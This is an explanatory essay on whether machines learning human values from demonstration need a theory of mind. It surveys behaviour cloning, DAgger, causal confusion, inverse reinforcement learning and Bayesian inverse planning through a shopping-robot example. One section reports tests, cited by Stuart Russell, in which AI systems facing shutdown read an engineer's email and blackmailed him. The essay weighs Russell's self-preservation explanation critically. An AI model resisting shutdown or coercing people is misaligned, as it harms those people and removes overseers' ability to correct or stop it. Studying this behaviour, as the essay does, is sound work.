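# Does learning human values from demonstration require a theory of mind?

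## What it means to learn values by watching people

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get machines to learn what people care about. Human preferences are vague and hard to write down as rules, so researchers mostly have the machine infer them from what people do. People infer each other's preferences in a similar way, using a theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to the person acting. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs this capacity to learn values from behaviour or whether copying the behaviour would be enough. They disagree partly on substance and partly because they use "theory of mind" and "need" in different senses.

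*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may like anchovies, or he may like tuna and have mistaken the tin for tuna. His behavior is the same either way, but a household robot that has watched him and now shops for him should buy anchovies in the first case and tuna in the second. If the robot also knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has some reason to think he made a mistake, and it can use Bayesian methods to estimate how likely that is.

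Ben's trip to the shelf is a demonstration, which means any human behaviour that a learner observes and learns from. Ben didn't mean to teach anything, but a demonstration doesn't have to be intentional. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Ben's policy covers every shelf he might stand in front of, but the robot has seen him at only one. A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions by how good they are for the agent. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) explain in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer usually supplies the reward function and the machine looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

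A value is something a person cares about across situations. De Font-Reaulx represents it as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they came across it, so Ben can value things he has never thought about. The goal of a single action is much narrower. Ben's goal at the shelf was to get that tin into his basket, and from this alone the robot can't tell whether he would still want it with fresh fish on offer, or whether he was shopping for his cat. Researchers usually represent values formally as reward functions. De Font-Reaulx thinks the usual way of scoring outcomes is incomplete, because a score alone can't show that Ben wants the tin for the sake of his supper.

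### Where the term comes from

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them helps predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the same problem.

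That result fits several explanations. Sarah may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she may have imagined herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, which would mean she credited him with a purpose but not with any knowledge of his own. Premack and Woodruff called this "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", and favoured a fuller account in which she also attributed knowledge to him. Their evidence for the fuller account was weak. Sarah did pick good outcomes for a trainer she liked (eight times out of eight) and mostly mishaps for a man she disliked, which is hard to explain if she was simply imagining herself in the cage. But when they tested whether she expected different things of an adult and a four-year-old, the results were uninformative, partly because children of about that age can do all the tasks they had chosen.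 Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question, unlike research on children.

The best-known test for children is about belief. Sally leaves an object in one place and goes out, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Langley and colleagues report that typically developing four-year-olds can correctly answer that Sally will look in the old place, though the ability is not fully stable until five or six.

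### How much of the mind

So a learner may attribute only purposes to a person, or much more, and people call both "theory of mind". Those who build machines haven't agreed on a meaning either. The editors' note in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "ravine" between scientific and engineering ideas of theory of mind. It is more useful to ask how much the robot has to model about Ben. There are roughly five levels.

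1. No model of the person. The robot records that Ben, at that shelf, takes that tin, and perhaps that shoppers like Ben do so at shelves like that one. *Chimpanzee minds* describes an animal version of this. A chimpanzee can group bristling hair and pursed lips together as a threat display, expect a charge to follow, and adjust its own behaviour, all without any concept of a mental state.
2. Goals. The robot takes Ben to be after something. The tin held anchovies, so he wants anchovies, and if the shop moves them to another aisle the robot will go and look for them there.
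3. Beliefs. Ben acts on the world as he takes it to be. He may want tuna and think that this is tuna.
4. Systematic errors. Ben goes wrong in regular ways. Say he never reads labels and grabs whatever is at eye level. Then ten tins of anchovies in ten weeks are poor evidence that he likes them.
5. The person's own view of the observer. Ben knows that the robot is watching. He may hold the tin up so that it can see the label, or he may buy the anchovies because he would rather not be seen with the cheap tuna.

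Inferring anything from goals upward counts as theory of mind in the sense used here. People who disagree about whether value learning needs a theory of mind can therefore both be right, if one means inferring goals and the other means inferring beliefs. Machine methods have tended to stay low on the scale. A 2022 survey by Langley and colleagues found more recent work on inferring preferences than on inferring beliefs.

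Even the full scale may leave out the concepts a person is using. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what a person values depends on the concepts they are using at the time, so a learner has to infer those as well. If Ben sorts tins into "goes on pasta" and "goes in sandwiches", a robot that tries to infer whether he prefers anchovies or tuna is using the wrong categories.

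### What the learner has to do

A prerequisite is always a prerequisite for something, and the robot might have any of three jobs.

The system might only have to reproduce what Ben does, filling the basket as he would. In that case, the tin he took by mistake belongs in the basket. Behaviour cloning, which trains a system to output the action the person took in each situation, aims to do this and makes no reference to Ben's mind.

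The robot might also have to pursue Ben's aims somewhere new, such as a shop with a fish counter and no tins. Shelf positions and packaging are no help there, so the robot needs some idea of what the tin was for. Even so, it may not need to work out Ben's goals explicitly. Langley and colleagues describe a method by Abbeel and Ng in which the learner comes close to an expert's performance by matching chosen features of the expert's behaviour, without identifying the reward function. The method still assumes that the expert is close to optimal and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, but it doesn't require a full account of what the expert wants.

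Ben is hardest to help when his own action is a mistake, as when he wants tuna but is holding anchovies. The robot has to recognise that his action doesn't fit what he wants, because copying his behaviour exactly would repeat the error. Ben would presumably be grateful for the correction. De Font-Reaulx ends on a less comfortable case, a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. With a good model of this man's beliefs, the machine could recognise his mistake, but that would not settle whether it should help him smoke.

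### Impossible, or only harder

The claim that learning values from demonstration requires a theory of mind could mean that no amount of data can replace one, or only that learning without one is harder. The first claim is much stronger, and a result by Mindermann and Armstrong comes closest to supporting it. As Langley and colleagues summarise it, a learner that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still cannot infer the person's reward function without assuming something about what they want or how rationally they act. Such an assumption is already a small piece of theory about the person, though it can be simple.

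*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction; Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that bears on the weaker claim. It simulated a robot car on a three-lane road with two trucks ahead of it. The robot does best by pulling into the left lane in front of a human driver, who will slow down to make room. One version of the robot assumed that the driver was optimising a reward function, so it only had to learn the weights, such as how much she cares about avoiding a collision compared with getting ahead. Another version treated the driver as a black box and fitted a neural network to her responses.

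The robot with the theory planned to merge in front from the start, before it had any data on how she reacts to other cars. The black-box robot failed to learn the manoeuvre from recorded interactions or from its own driving, where it kept letting her pass and so never collected data on what she would do if it pulled in. It matched the first robot only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples of the ideal manoeuvre, and then it needed about ten times as much data.

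The "driver" was a program, though, and in this first round it worked exactly as the robot's theory assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver so that the theory was wrong, by giving it blind spots, having it plan only one step ahead, or having it insist on staying in front of the robot. The black box matched the theory-based robot in most of these cases but never beat it. This was partly luck, because the theory's wrong predictions happened to compensate for a short-sighted planner, and they expect that in general a black box with enough of the right data would do better. I read the experiment as evidence for "harder", but the learner may also be unable to easily collect the data it lacks.

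### Two positions

Langley and colleagues call the ability to infer mental states a prerequisite for integrating AI into society, especially in cars and health care. Their claim is about AI living among people, but their reasoning also applies to value learning. They imagine a child on one side of a road and an ice-cream truck on the other. A human driver slows down because the child may want ice cream, while a car that cannot infer the child's possible intentions may not detect a hazard.

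A car that had seen enough children run towards ice-cream trucks would slow down too. Premack and Woodruff had already drawn a similar distinction between familiar situations, where associations are enough, and novel ones, where expectations come from a theory. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026), who also co-wrote the 2022 review, now bases the case for a theory of mind on rare situations and on the need to explain why people act as they do. He acknowledges that unless theories of other minds are built in, the learner must infer them from the same observations as everything else, and he leaves open how they could then make up for missing observations.

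The opposing view is that enough data may make a built-in theory of mind unnecessary, or may produce one that nobody designed. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to watch simulated agents in small grid worlds and predict what they would do next. Although the network did not have to work out reward functions, its internal summaries of the agents sorted them by the object they preferred, and it passed a grid-world version of the Sally and Anne test. This is better evidence that a theory of mind can arise from data than that a learner can do without one. But the designers had given the network a separate component for the agent's current mental state. Langley and colleagues also cite an estimate by Jara-Ettinger that the network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, or 175,000 labelled demonstrations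 for every day of the infant's life.

More recent work falls between the two camps. In *MindZero* (2026), language models that also process images learn to state explicit hypotheses about a person's desires, beliefs and goals from behaviour alone, without labels for those mental states. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) says that whether advanced AI would understand human values "was never in question". Its concern is that a better theory of mind is "dual-use", since it might also help AI systems cooperate with each other against people.

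*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the beliefs level adds, at least in simulation. Simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. Removing the model's belief component changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point on the standard tests, while removing the desire component reduced it substantially. This is only weak evidence for stopping at goals, because the full model was already poor at detecting false beliefs, scoring about 33 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

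The belief component also has a use that predictive accuracy doesn't measure. Doering and colleagues can edit it so that the pedestrian believes a place is closed, and the model then rates that place a less likely destination. Ben's robot would need a similar way to change the beliefs in its model of him. It may be able to predict his next tin from his past tins, but to help him it has to work out which tin he would have taken if he had read the label. However, Doering and colleagues trained their model on belief labels from the simulator, and a robot watching a real shopper wouldn't have those labels.

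## Copying what people do, and where copying fails

Behaviour cloning uses no model of Ben. The designers record a person at work as a long list of pairs, each a situation and the action the person took in it. For a self-driving car, a pair might be a camera image and a steering angle. The designers then pick a family of candidate policies, usually a neural network with adjustable settings, and a loss, which measures how badly a policy's output matches the recorded actions. The simplest loss is the share of pairs on which the policy's action differs from the person's. With log loss, which is more common, the network gives every possible action a probability, and the penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the settings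 to minimize the total penalty.

The result is a policy. The robot feeds in what its camera sees and carries out an action that the network rates as likely. Nobody had to tell it what the person was trying to do, and for many skills nobody could have. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which is easier to show than to write down. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call cloning a foundation of large-scale robot control, citing recent systems from NVIDIA and the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Copying clearly works well for many physical skills, but it fails for several reasons, and only some of them involve the person's mind.

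### Small errors that grow

A clone trains on the situations that the person got into, but when it runs, its own actions affect which situations it meets. If a clone driving a car drifts a little towards the kerb, it has few examples of steering back to draw on, because good drivers rarely drift that far. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes the car further off course.

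Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the clone departs from the expert on a share ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert visits. If the task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total penalty is at most the expert's plus T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the clone would average 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake per run if errors had no knock-on effects. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. This worst case can happen to a robot that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right from the expert's positions. Its error rate is exactly 0.01, but if the first mistake leaves it somewhere it can't get back from, all 100 steps go wrong.

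*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for a milder case, in which a learner trains with access to the correct previous output and then has to rely on its own outputs. With the same numbers, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The designers train a clone on the expert's demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. They ask the expert what she would have done in each one, add her answers to the data, train again, and repeat. The extra loss is now roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the clones actually visited and u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over right after it. If she can recover at once, u is about 1, and the 100 in the example drops to about 1 plus a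 constant. If nobody could recover, u can be as large as T, and the extra rounds don't improve the guarantee.

Ross and colleagues tried this with human demonstrations in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so bad drivers fall off. Plain cloning got no better with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and few showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the plain clone kept getting stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of what to do when it was right in front of one.

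DAgger records what an expert would do, but not her reasons. Compounding error is therefore a statistical failure that the right feedback can correct without any theory of her mind. DAgger is still in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method and applies a variant of it to robot policies.

### When the penalty disappears

The T² bound made plain cloning look much worse than methods that can consult the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of this gap comes from the loss and from how earlier researchers analysed it. The older analysis bounds the clone's average error per step, then multiplies it by the length of the task. Using log loss, Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run. If the expert always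 acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is the same whether it is measured over the expert's runs or the clone's, so the clone's drift into new situations adds no extra penalty.

For an expert of this kind, the clone's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidates and a thousand demonstrations, one can be 99% sure that the shortfall is at most about 15% of R, whether a run has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length of the run, so the shortfall grows in proportion to length. That still beats growth with the square, and it matches what DAgger achieves when the expert can recover quickly.

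The result holds only if the candidates include the expert's own policy and the same network settings are used at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly with data, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the clones did not do noticeably worse on longer runs. But their experts were neural networks and the clones had the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. There is no such guarantee for a person like Ben, and when the candidates can only approximate the expert, the bound can again depend on the length of the task.

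Continuous actions, such as steering, pose another difficulty because a learner can't match them exactly, the way it can match a choice between two buttons. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that Foster's guarantee does not carry over to this setting. They construct systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, but the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations still grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens because the demonstrations don't reveal which of two physical systems the learner is in, and no such policy can both imitate the expert closely and keep both systems steady.

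Their result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, if the learner can't try anything out. If a robot used the same recordings to infer what the demonstrator wanted, and ended up with the same simple kind of policy, its errors would compound in the same way. I take this as fairly strong evidence that compounding error isn't caused by a missing theory of mind. The remedies Simchowitz and colleagues discuss also concern movement. Demonstrations that cover more varied situations help, and so does "action chunking", where the robot commits to several actions before it looks again.

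It is less clear why chunking works. One proposed explanation, that the robot has fewer chances to go wrong because it makes fewer decisions, can't be complete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with a policy that decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. In theory that policy reduces compounding error by exactly the same amount as chunking, and in practice it performs about as well.

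More data of the same kind doesn't always help either. Park and Levine built simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted demonstrators that move somewhat like people and occasionally make mistakes and recover. Although they could generate unlimited fresh demonstrations, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on the two tasks tested, while clones that committed to 25 at a time did well. In another comparison, 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly worse results than 10,000 from the same source, and Park and Levine don't yet have a definite explanation. The scripts set waypoints in advance, so an arm's next movement depends on a plan that its current position doesn't fully reveal. That may be part of why single-step copying fails, although Park and Levine treat it as only one hypothesis.

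### Copying the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical models trained to copy a driver. One is shown the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other is shown only the road. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions very well but drives badly, because the light doesn't come on until the model brakes. The second model has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on things like pedestrians.

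Something similar happens with more realistic inputs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which one clone saw the car's recent path and another did not. The clone with the history was better at predicting held-out demonstrations, which is the usual check on a trained model. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the collision counts varied a lot. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common version of this problem, in which a clone relies on the expert's previous action. Since people often continue what they were just doing, the clone can do well in training by repeating that action.

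To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a guess about what the expert was responding to. They test the guesses either by letting the resulting policies act and comparing the total reward, or by asking the expert about situations where the guesses disagree most. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough. Asking the expert also helped on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

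This fix requires only a thin model of the driver. The learner has to find out that pedestrians make her brake and that the light doesn't, but not what she wants. If it had a model of her goals that showed she brakes to avoid hitting people, it could rule out the light without any trials. The trials also need a score. A game supplies one automatically, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a good shopping trip for Ben.

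### What the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the cause of an action is missing from the recordings. Suppose Ben looks in his cupboard before he leaves home and buys whichever tin has run out. The robot, which only records him in the shop, sees him buy anchovies on half the trips and tuna on the other half. Recording more shopping trips won't show it what was in the cupboard.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a simple example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, so she always opens the right box. The learner sees which box she opens and what is inside. In its records, she opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. This predicts the expert perfectly, since whichever box she opens will contain a prize.

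Now the learner has to play without being told where the prize is. It copies the expert by opening each box half the time. Because every box she opened held a prize, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was because she knew. The learner treats its own random choice as the same kind of evidence.

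The fix is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which can affect what happens next but are not evidence of what was already true. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the chance of finding it by opening box 1 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. What the learner finds inside is still evidence, so if the prize stays where it is, a learner that finds a frog knows to open the other box next time. Ortega and colleagues argue that, under broad conditions, a learner that updates this way will converge on the expert's policy over repeated rounds.

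So feedback from the world can help even when more recordings can't. But the calculation depends on knowing that the prize's location influenced the expert's choice. In this example, the designers had to notice that she knew something the learner doesn't, which is a small piece of the beliefs level of modelling. A robot that had to discover for itself that Ben had been looking in his cupboard would need to do more of that modelling.

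### Copied mistakes

In all the failures so far, the clone does something the person would not have done. Ben's mistakes are different, because a better copy reproduces them more faithfully. If he takes the wrong tin on one trip in ten and nothing visible distinguishes those trips, the policy with the lowest log loss takes the wrong tin with probability 0.1. More data only makes this estimate more accurate. Foster and colleagues don't assume the expert is good, and their guarantee only limits how far the clone can fall short of the expert.

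The robot can avoid copying Ben's rare slips by always doing what he does most often. This removes the one bad trip in ten without any theory about him. It stops working when the mistake is a habit. If Ben grabs whatever is at eye level on most trips, the robot will copy that mistake.

DAgger may not help either. Suppose the robot stops at the shelf and asks Ben which tin to take. If he still believes the anchovies are tuna, he will point to the anchovies. His answer would change if the robot showed him the label first, but the robot wouldn't know to do that unless it suspected he hadn't read it.

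A robot that learned from Ben's complaints at supper could stop buying anchovies without knowing why he had bought them, but it would no longer be learning only from demonstrations. Mindermann and Armstrong's point applies here too, because the recordings don't mark which actions were mistakes, and the robot would have to assume something about Ben to identify them.

### Whose coffee?

Copying can go wrong even when the person makes no mistakes. Every morning Ben walks to the kitchen, makes coffee and takes it for himself. A robot that copies him exactly also makes coffee and takes it for itself, which is useless to Ben, who wanted the robot to bring him one.

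Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer Ben's goal, but his behaviour fits "Ben has coffee" and "whoever is acting has coffee" equally well, because Ben was the one acting every time. A robot that adopts the second goal will try to get coffee for itself. Watching more mornings of the same kind won't distinguish the two goals, though seeing Ben bring a cup to someone else would help. The designers can also specify that the wants the robot infers are Ben's and that its job is to satisfy them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes that the person and the robot are both working towards the person's reward.

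For many jobs, it hardly matters whether a robot learns to protect itself or the person. If a car trained to imitate a driver copies her concern for her own safety, its passengers benefit because they are inside it. The difference matters when the robot's interests can conflict with the person's, as they might over whether the robot stays switched on.

### Russell's claim about self-preservation

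Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a much larger version of this argument in November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said that around 2020 the field had turned to imitating people by training systems on vast amounts of human writing and speech. The people who produced that data want to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse, win votes and gain power. He said the likely result is "entities that have all of those same objectives". A second Hindustan Times report on the session, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, describes self-preservation as a by-product of this training.

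For evidence, Russell pointed to tests in which a system believes that somebody may turn it off. In these tests, systems have gone through the email of the engineer responsible, found that he was doing something wrong, and blackmailed him. Russell takes this to show a "very strong self-preservation instinct", which could one day give AI systems a reason to act against people first.

If the tests went as he describes, they are good evidence that some systems will act to avoid being shut down in at least some settings, but much weaker evidence about why. A system with almost any task has a reason to stay on, because it can't finish the task once it is off. The robot bringing Ben his coffee would have this reason even if it had never copied a human and had no goal of surviving for its own sake. Companies also train language models with rewards after the imitation stage, so the behaviour could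 come from that training instead. And a model trained on many stories about threatened characters might continue such a story when a test resembles one, without pursuing survival anywhere else.

The argument also has a gap. Cloning rewards a system for matching what people do, which it could achieve without sharing their objectives. It could instead represent those objectives in order to predict people, as the grid-world network of Rabinowitz and colleagues did when it sorted agents by the object they preferred, without pursuing the objects itself. Russell's examples also tend to involve self-interest. People write a great deal about looking after their children and keeping promises, and if imitation passes on objectives at all, it should pass on some of those too.

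None of this shows that Russell is wrong. Running the same shutdown tests on a system trained only by imitation, and again after reward training, would help test his explanation, provided many of the scenarios don't read like a story about a threatened machine. If the system already resisted shutdown before reward training in most scenarios, including those where it had no unfinished task, his explanation would look considerably stronger.

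## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

A cloned policy stores what Ben does in each situation. A learner can instead infer his goals from his actions, as people do all the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand, or she may be erratic. A passer-by can think of all these explanations within seconds and will find some more plausible than others.

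Baker and colleagues compare this to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and seeing works back from the image to the scene. In the same way, planning turns a person's goals and beliefs into actions, and inverse planning works back from the actions. Ben's robot would go through four steps:

1. Propose some things Ben might want and some things he might believe about the shop, and give each combination a prior probability.
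2. Plan forward from each combination, to find what a person with those wants and beliefs would probably do at the shelf.
3. Compare the plans with what Ben actually did.
4. Update by Bayes' rule. Multiply each prior by the probability of Ben's action under that combination, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

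The robot's theory of Ben is mostly in the second step, which needs a rule for how goals and beliefs lead to actions. This step also takes the most computation, since even ten possible goals and ten possible beliefs require the robot to work out a hundred plans. In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger says that the amount of computation limits the practical use of these methods.

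### From one reward function to many

Computer scientists reached nearly the same procedure from a different direction. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed to be optimal. They first described all the reward functions for which the observed policy would be optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two apply when the learner knows the whole policy, and the third when it has seen only samples of the behaviour.

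A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. If nothing matters to a person, no policy is better than any other, so whatever they do is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to prefer some reward functions to others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes one of their choices, an adjustable penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few situations. A larger penalty gives a simpler reward function. This preference for simplicity is an assumption the designers add, because nothing in the behaviour supports it.

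Ramachandran and Amir later replaced the single answer with a probability for each possible reward function, which combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions. This version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) closely resembles the four steps above, with reward functions in place of goals. But it still leaves out beliefs, since the learner is given a model of how the world works and infers only the reward.

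### How reliably people choose well

If the robot assumed that Ben always takes the best action, a single slip could mislead it permanently. A tuna-lover would never take anchovies, so after one tin of anchovies the probability that Ben likes tuna would be zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Most designers assume instead that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often:

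P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) measures how good action a is in situation s for someone with goal g, including its later consequences. The sum runs over all the actions a′ the person could have taken. β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the person's choices depend on Q.

Suppose there are only two actions and one is better by 1 unit. With β = 0 the person picks at random. With β = 1 she takes the better action about 73% of the time, with β = 3 about 95%, and with β = 4.6 about 99%. The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, so Ben should pick his second-favourite tuna more often than a tin he can't stand.

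β also controls how much the robot learns from each action. With β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching Ben teaches the robot nothing. With a high β one action can nearly settle the matter. Baker and colleagues describe the trade-off for people walking to a goal. A high β fits those who take the shortest path very well and those who wander very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none of them closely.

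### Ben's tin in numbers

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that Ben likes anchovies and 0.9 that he likes tuna. Someone who likes anchovies would take this tin with probability 0.95. What the robot should conclude then depends on how often someone who likes tuna would take it. Say that he would do so with probability 0.05, made up of 0.04 for misreading the tin and 0.01 for a plain slip of the hand. When Ben takes the tin, the probability that he likes anchovies becomes

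(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

The remaining 0.32 divides into about 0.26 for a tuna-lover who misread the tin and 0.06 for a tuna-lover whose hand slipped.

A robot that works only at the goals level assumes that Ben knows what is in the tin, so it treats mistakes as rare noise, with probability 0.01. It calculates a probability of 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009) ≈ 0.91. Both robots saw the same action and started from the same prior, but the one that understands Ben less is much more confident. If they had good evidence that he hates anchovies, say a prior of 0.001, the robot that allows for misreading would put the probability at about 0.02 after seeing him take the tin.

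Next, Ben turns the tin round, reads the label and puts it back. He has just read the word "anchovies", so he can't be putting the tin back because he misread it. He would put it back with probability 0.99 if he likes tuna, but only 0.01, the chance of a slip, if he likes anchovies. The robot that models beliefs therefore lowers its probability that Ben likes anchovies from 0.68 to about 0.02, and it now assigns a probability of about 0.78 to his having misread the tin at first.

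The goals-only robot can't use the label in this way. If Ben likes anchovies, putting the tin back was a slip, and if he likes tuna, taking it was. Either way he made one slip, so the two actions nearly cancel out as evidence and the robot's estimate of what he likes barely changes.

| How the robot explains mistakes | Probability that Ben likes anchovies after he takes the tin | After he reads the label and puts it back |
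|---|---|---|
| Slips only, probability 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Slips only, probability 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Misreading (0.04) and slips (0.01) | 0.68 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the designers lower β so that slips are more common. This gives the right answer for the first action but not for the second. The gap between the robots is wider if they start with a prior of 0.5, meaning no information about which fish Ben prefers. The goals-only robots would then end at about 0.5 and the robot that models beliefs at about 0.16.

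Two workarounds don't need a general model of beliefs. The designers could give the robot a rule that people slip less often after reading a label. That would work, but the rule is a small piece of belief modelling, and they would need separate rules for price tags and opaque bags. Or the robot could look only at what ends up in the basket. This is cruder still and gives the right answer here, but it fails on the trips when Ben never looks at the label.

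### Do people reason like this?

Baker and colleagues tested whether the procedure matches the way people infer goals. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a room with a wall in it and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. They told the viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the dot's path, the stopping point, the position of goal C and whether the wall had a gap in it.

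When the wall was solid, a dot going around it might have been heading for A or B, and the viewers gave the two similar ratings. When the wall had a gap and the dot took the same path around it, they rated B considerably lower, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The viewers' ratings therefore depended on a route the dot could have taken but didn't.

Baker and colleagues compared three planning models with a rule of thumb. In the first model the alien keeps a single goal throughout, in the second it can change its goal along the way, and in the third it can stop at a subgoal first. The rule of thumb is that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The model with changing goals fitted the ratings best, with β at 2 and a probability of 0.25 that the goal changes after each step. The rule of thumb and the planning models make much the same predictions for many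 simple paths, so the experiment had to include some complicated paths to distinguish them.

This is good evidence that people can infer goals by something like inverse planning, at least in a maze. But Baker and colleagues told participants that the aliens were heading somewhere, so participants didn't have to work out that the dot had goals. They also chose the values of β and the other parameters that best fitted the ratings. Finally, they measured how well the model agreed with human observers, so the result doesn't show how often either would be right about a real person.

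The planning models in the maze experiments assumed that the alien could see everything, so its beliefs were always true. A 2017 study by Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled people whose beliefs could be wrong. In its best-known example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. The natural explanation is that he wanted a third kind of truck, a Mexican one, and thought it might be round the corner.

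To reach this answer, an inverse planner has to account for wants and beliefs together. The student would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he liked Lebanese food best. Only a student who hoped to find the Mexican truck would have had good reason to make both walks. Jara-Ettinger's review reports that Bayesian models of this kind produce human-like judgements about goals, beliefs and desires in simple two-dimensional displays.

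A model can also infer mental states directly from visible cues, without reasoning about planning, for example by learning that people usually want the thing they walk towards. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2017 study as showing that such cue-based models predict less accurately than models that reason through the person's mental states. The food truck example suggests why. There is no Mexican truck for the student to walk towards, so a model that relies on his distance from each truck has no cue for what he wants most. But a cue-based model could do fine on the many days when people walk to the truck they like.

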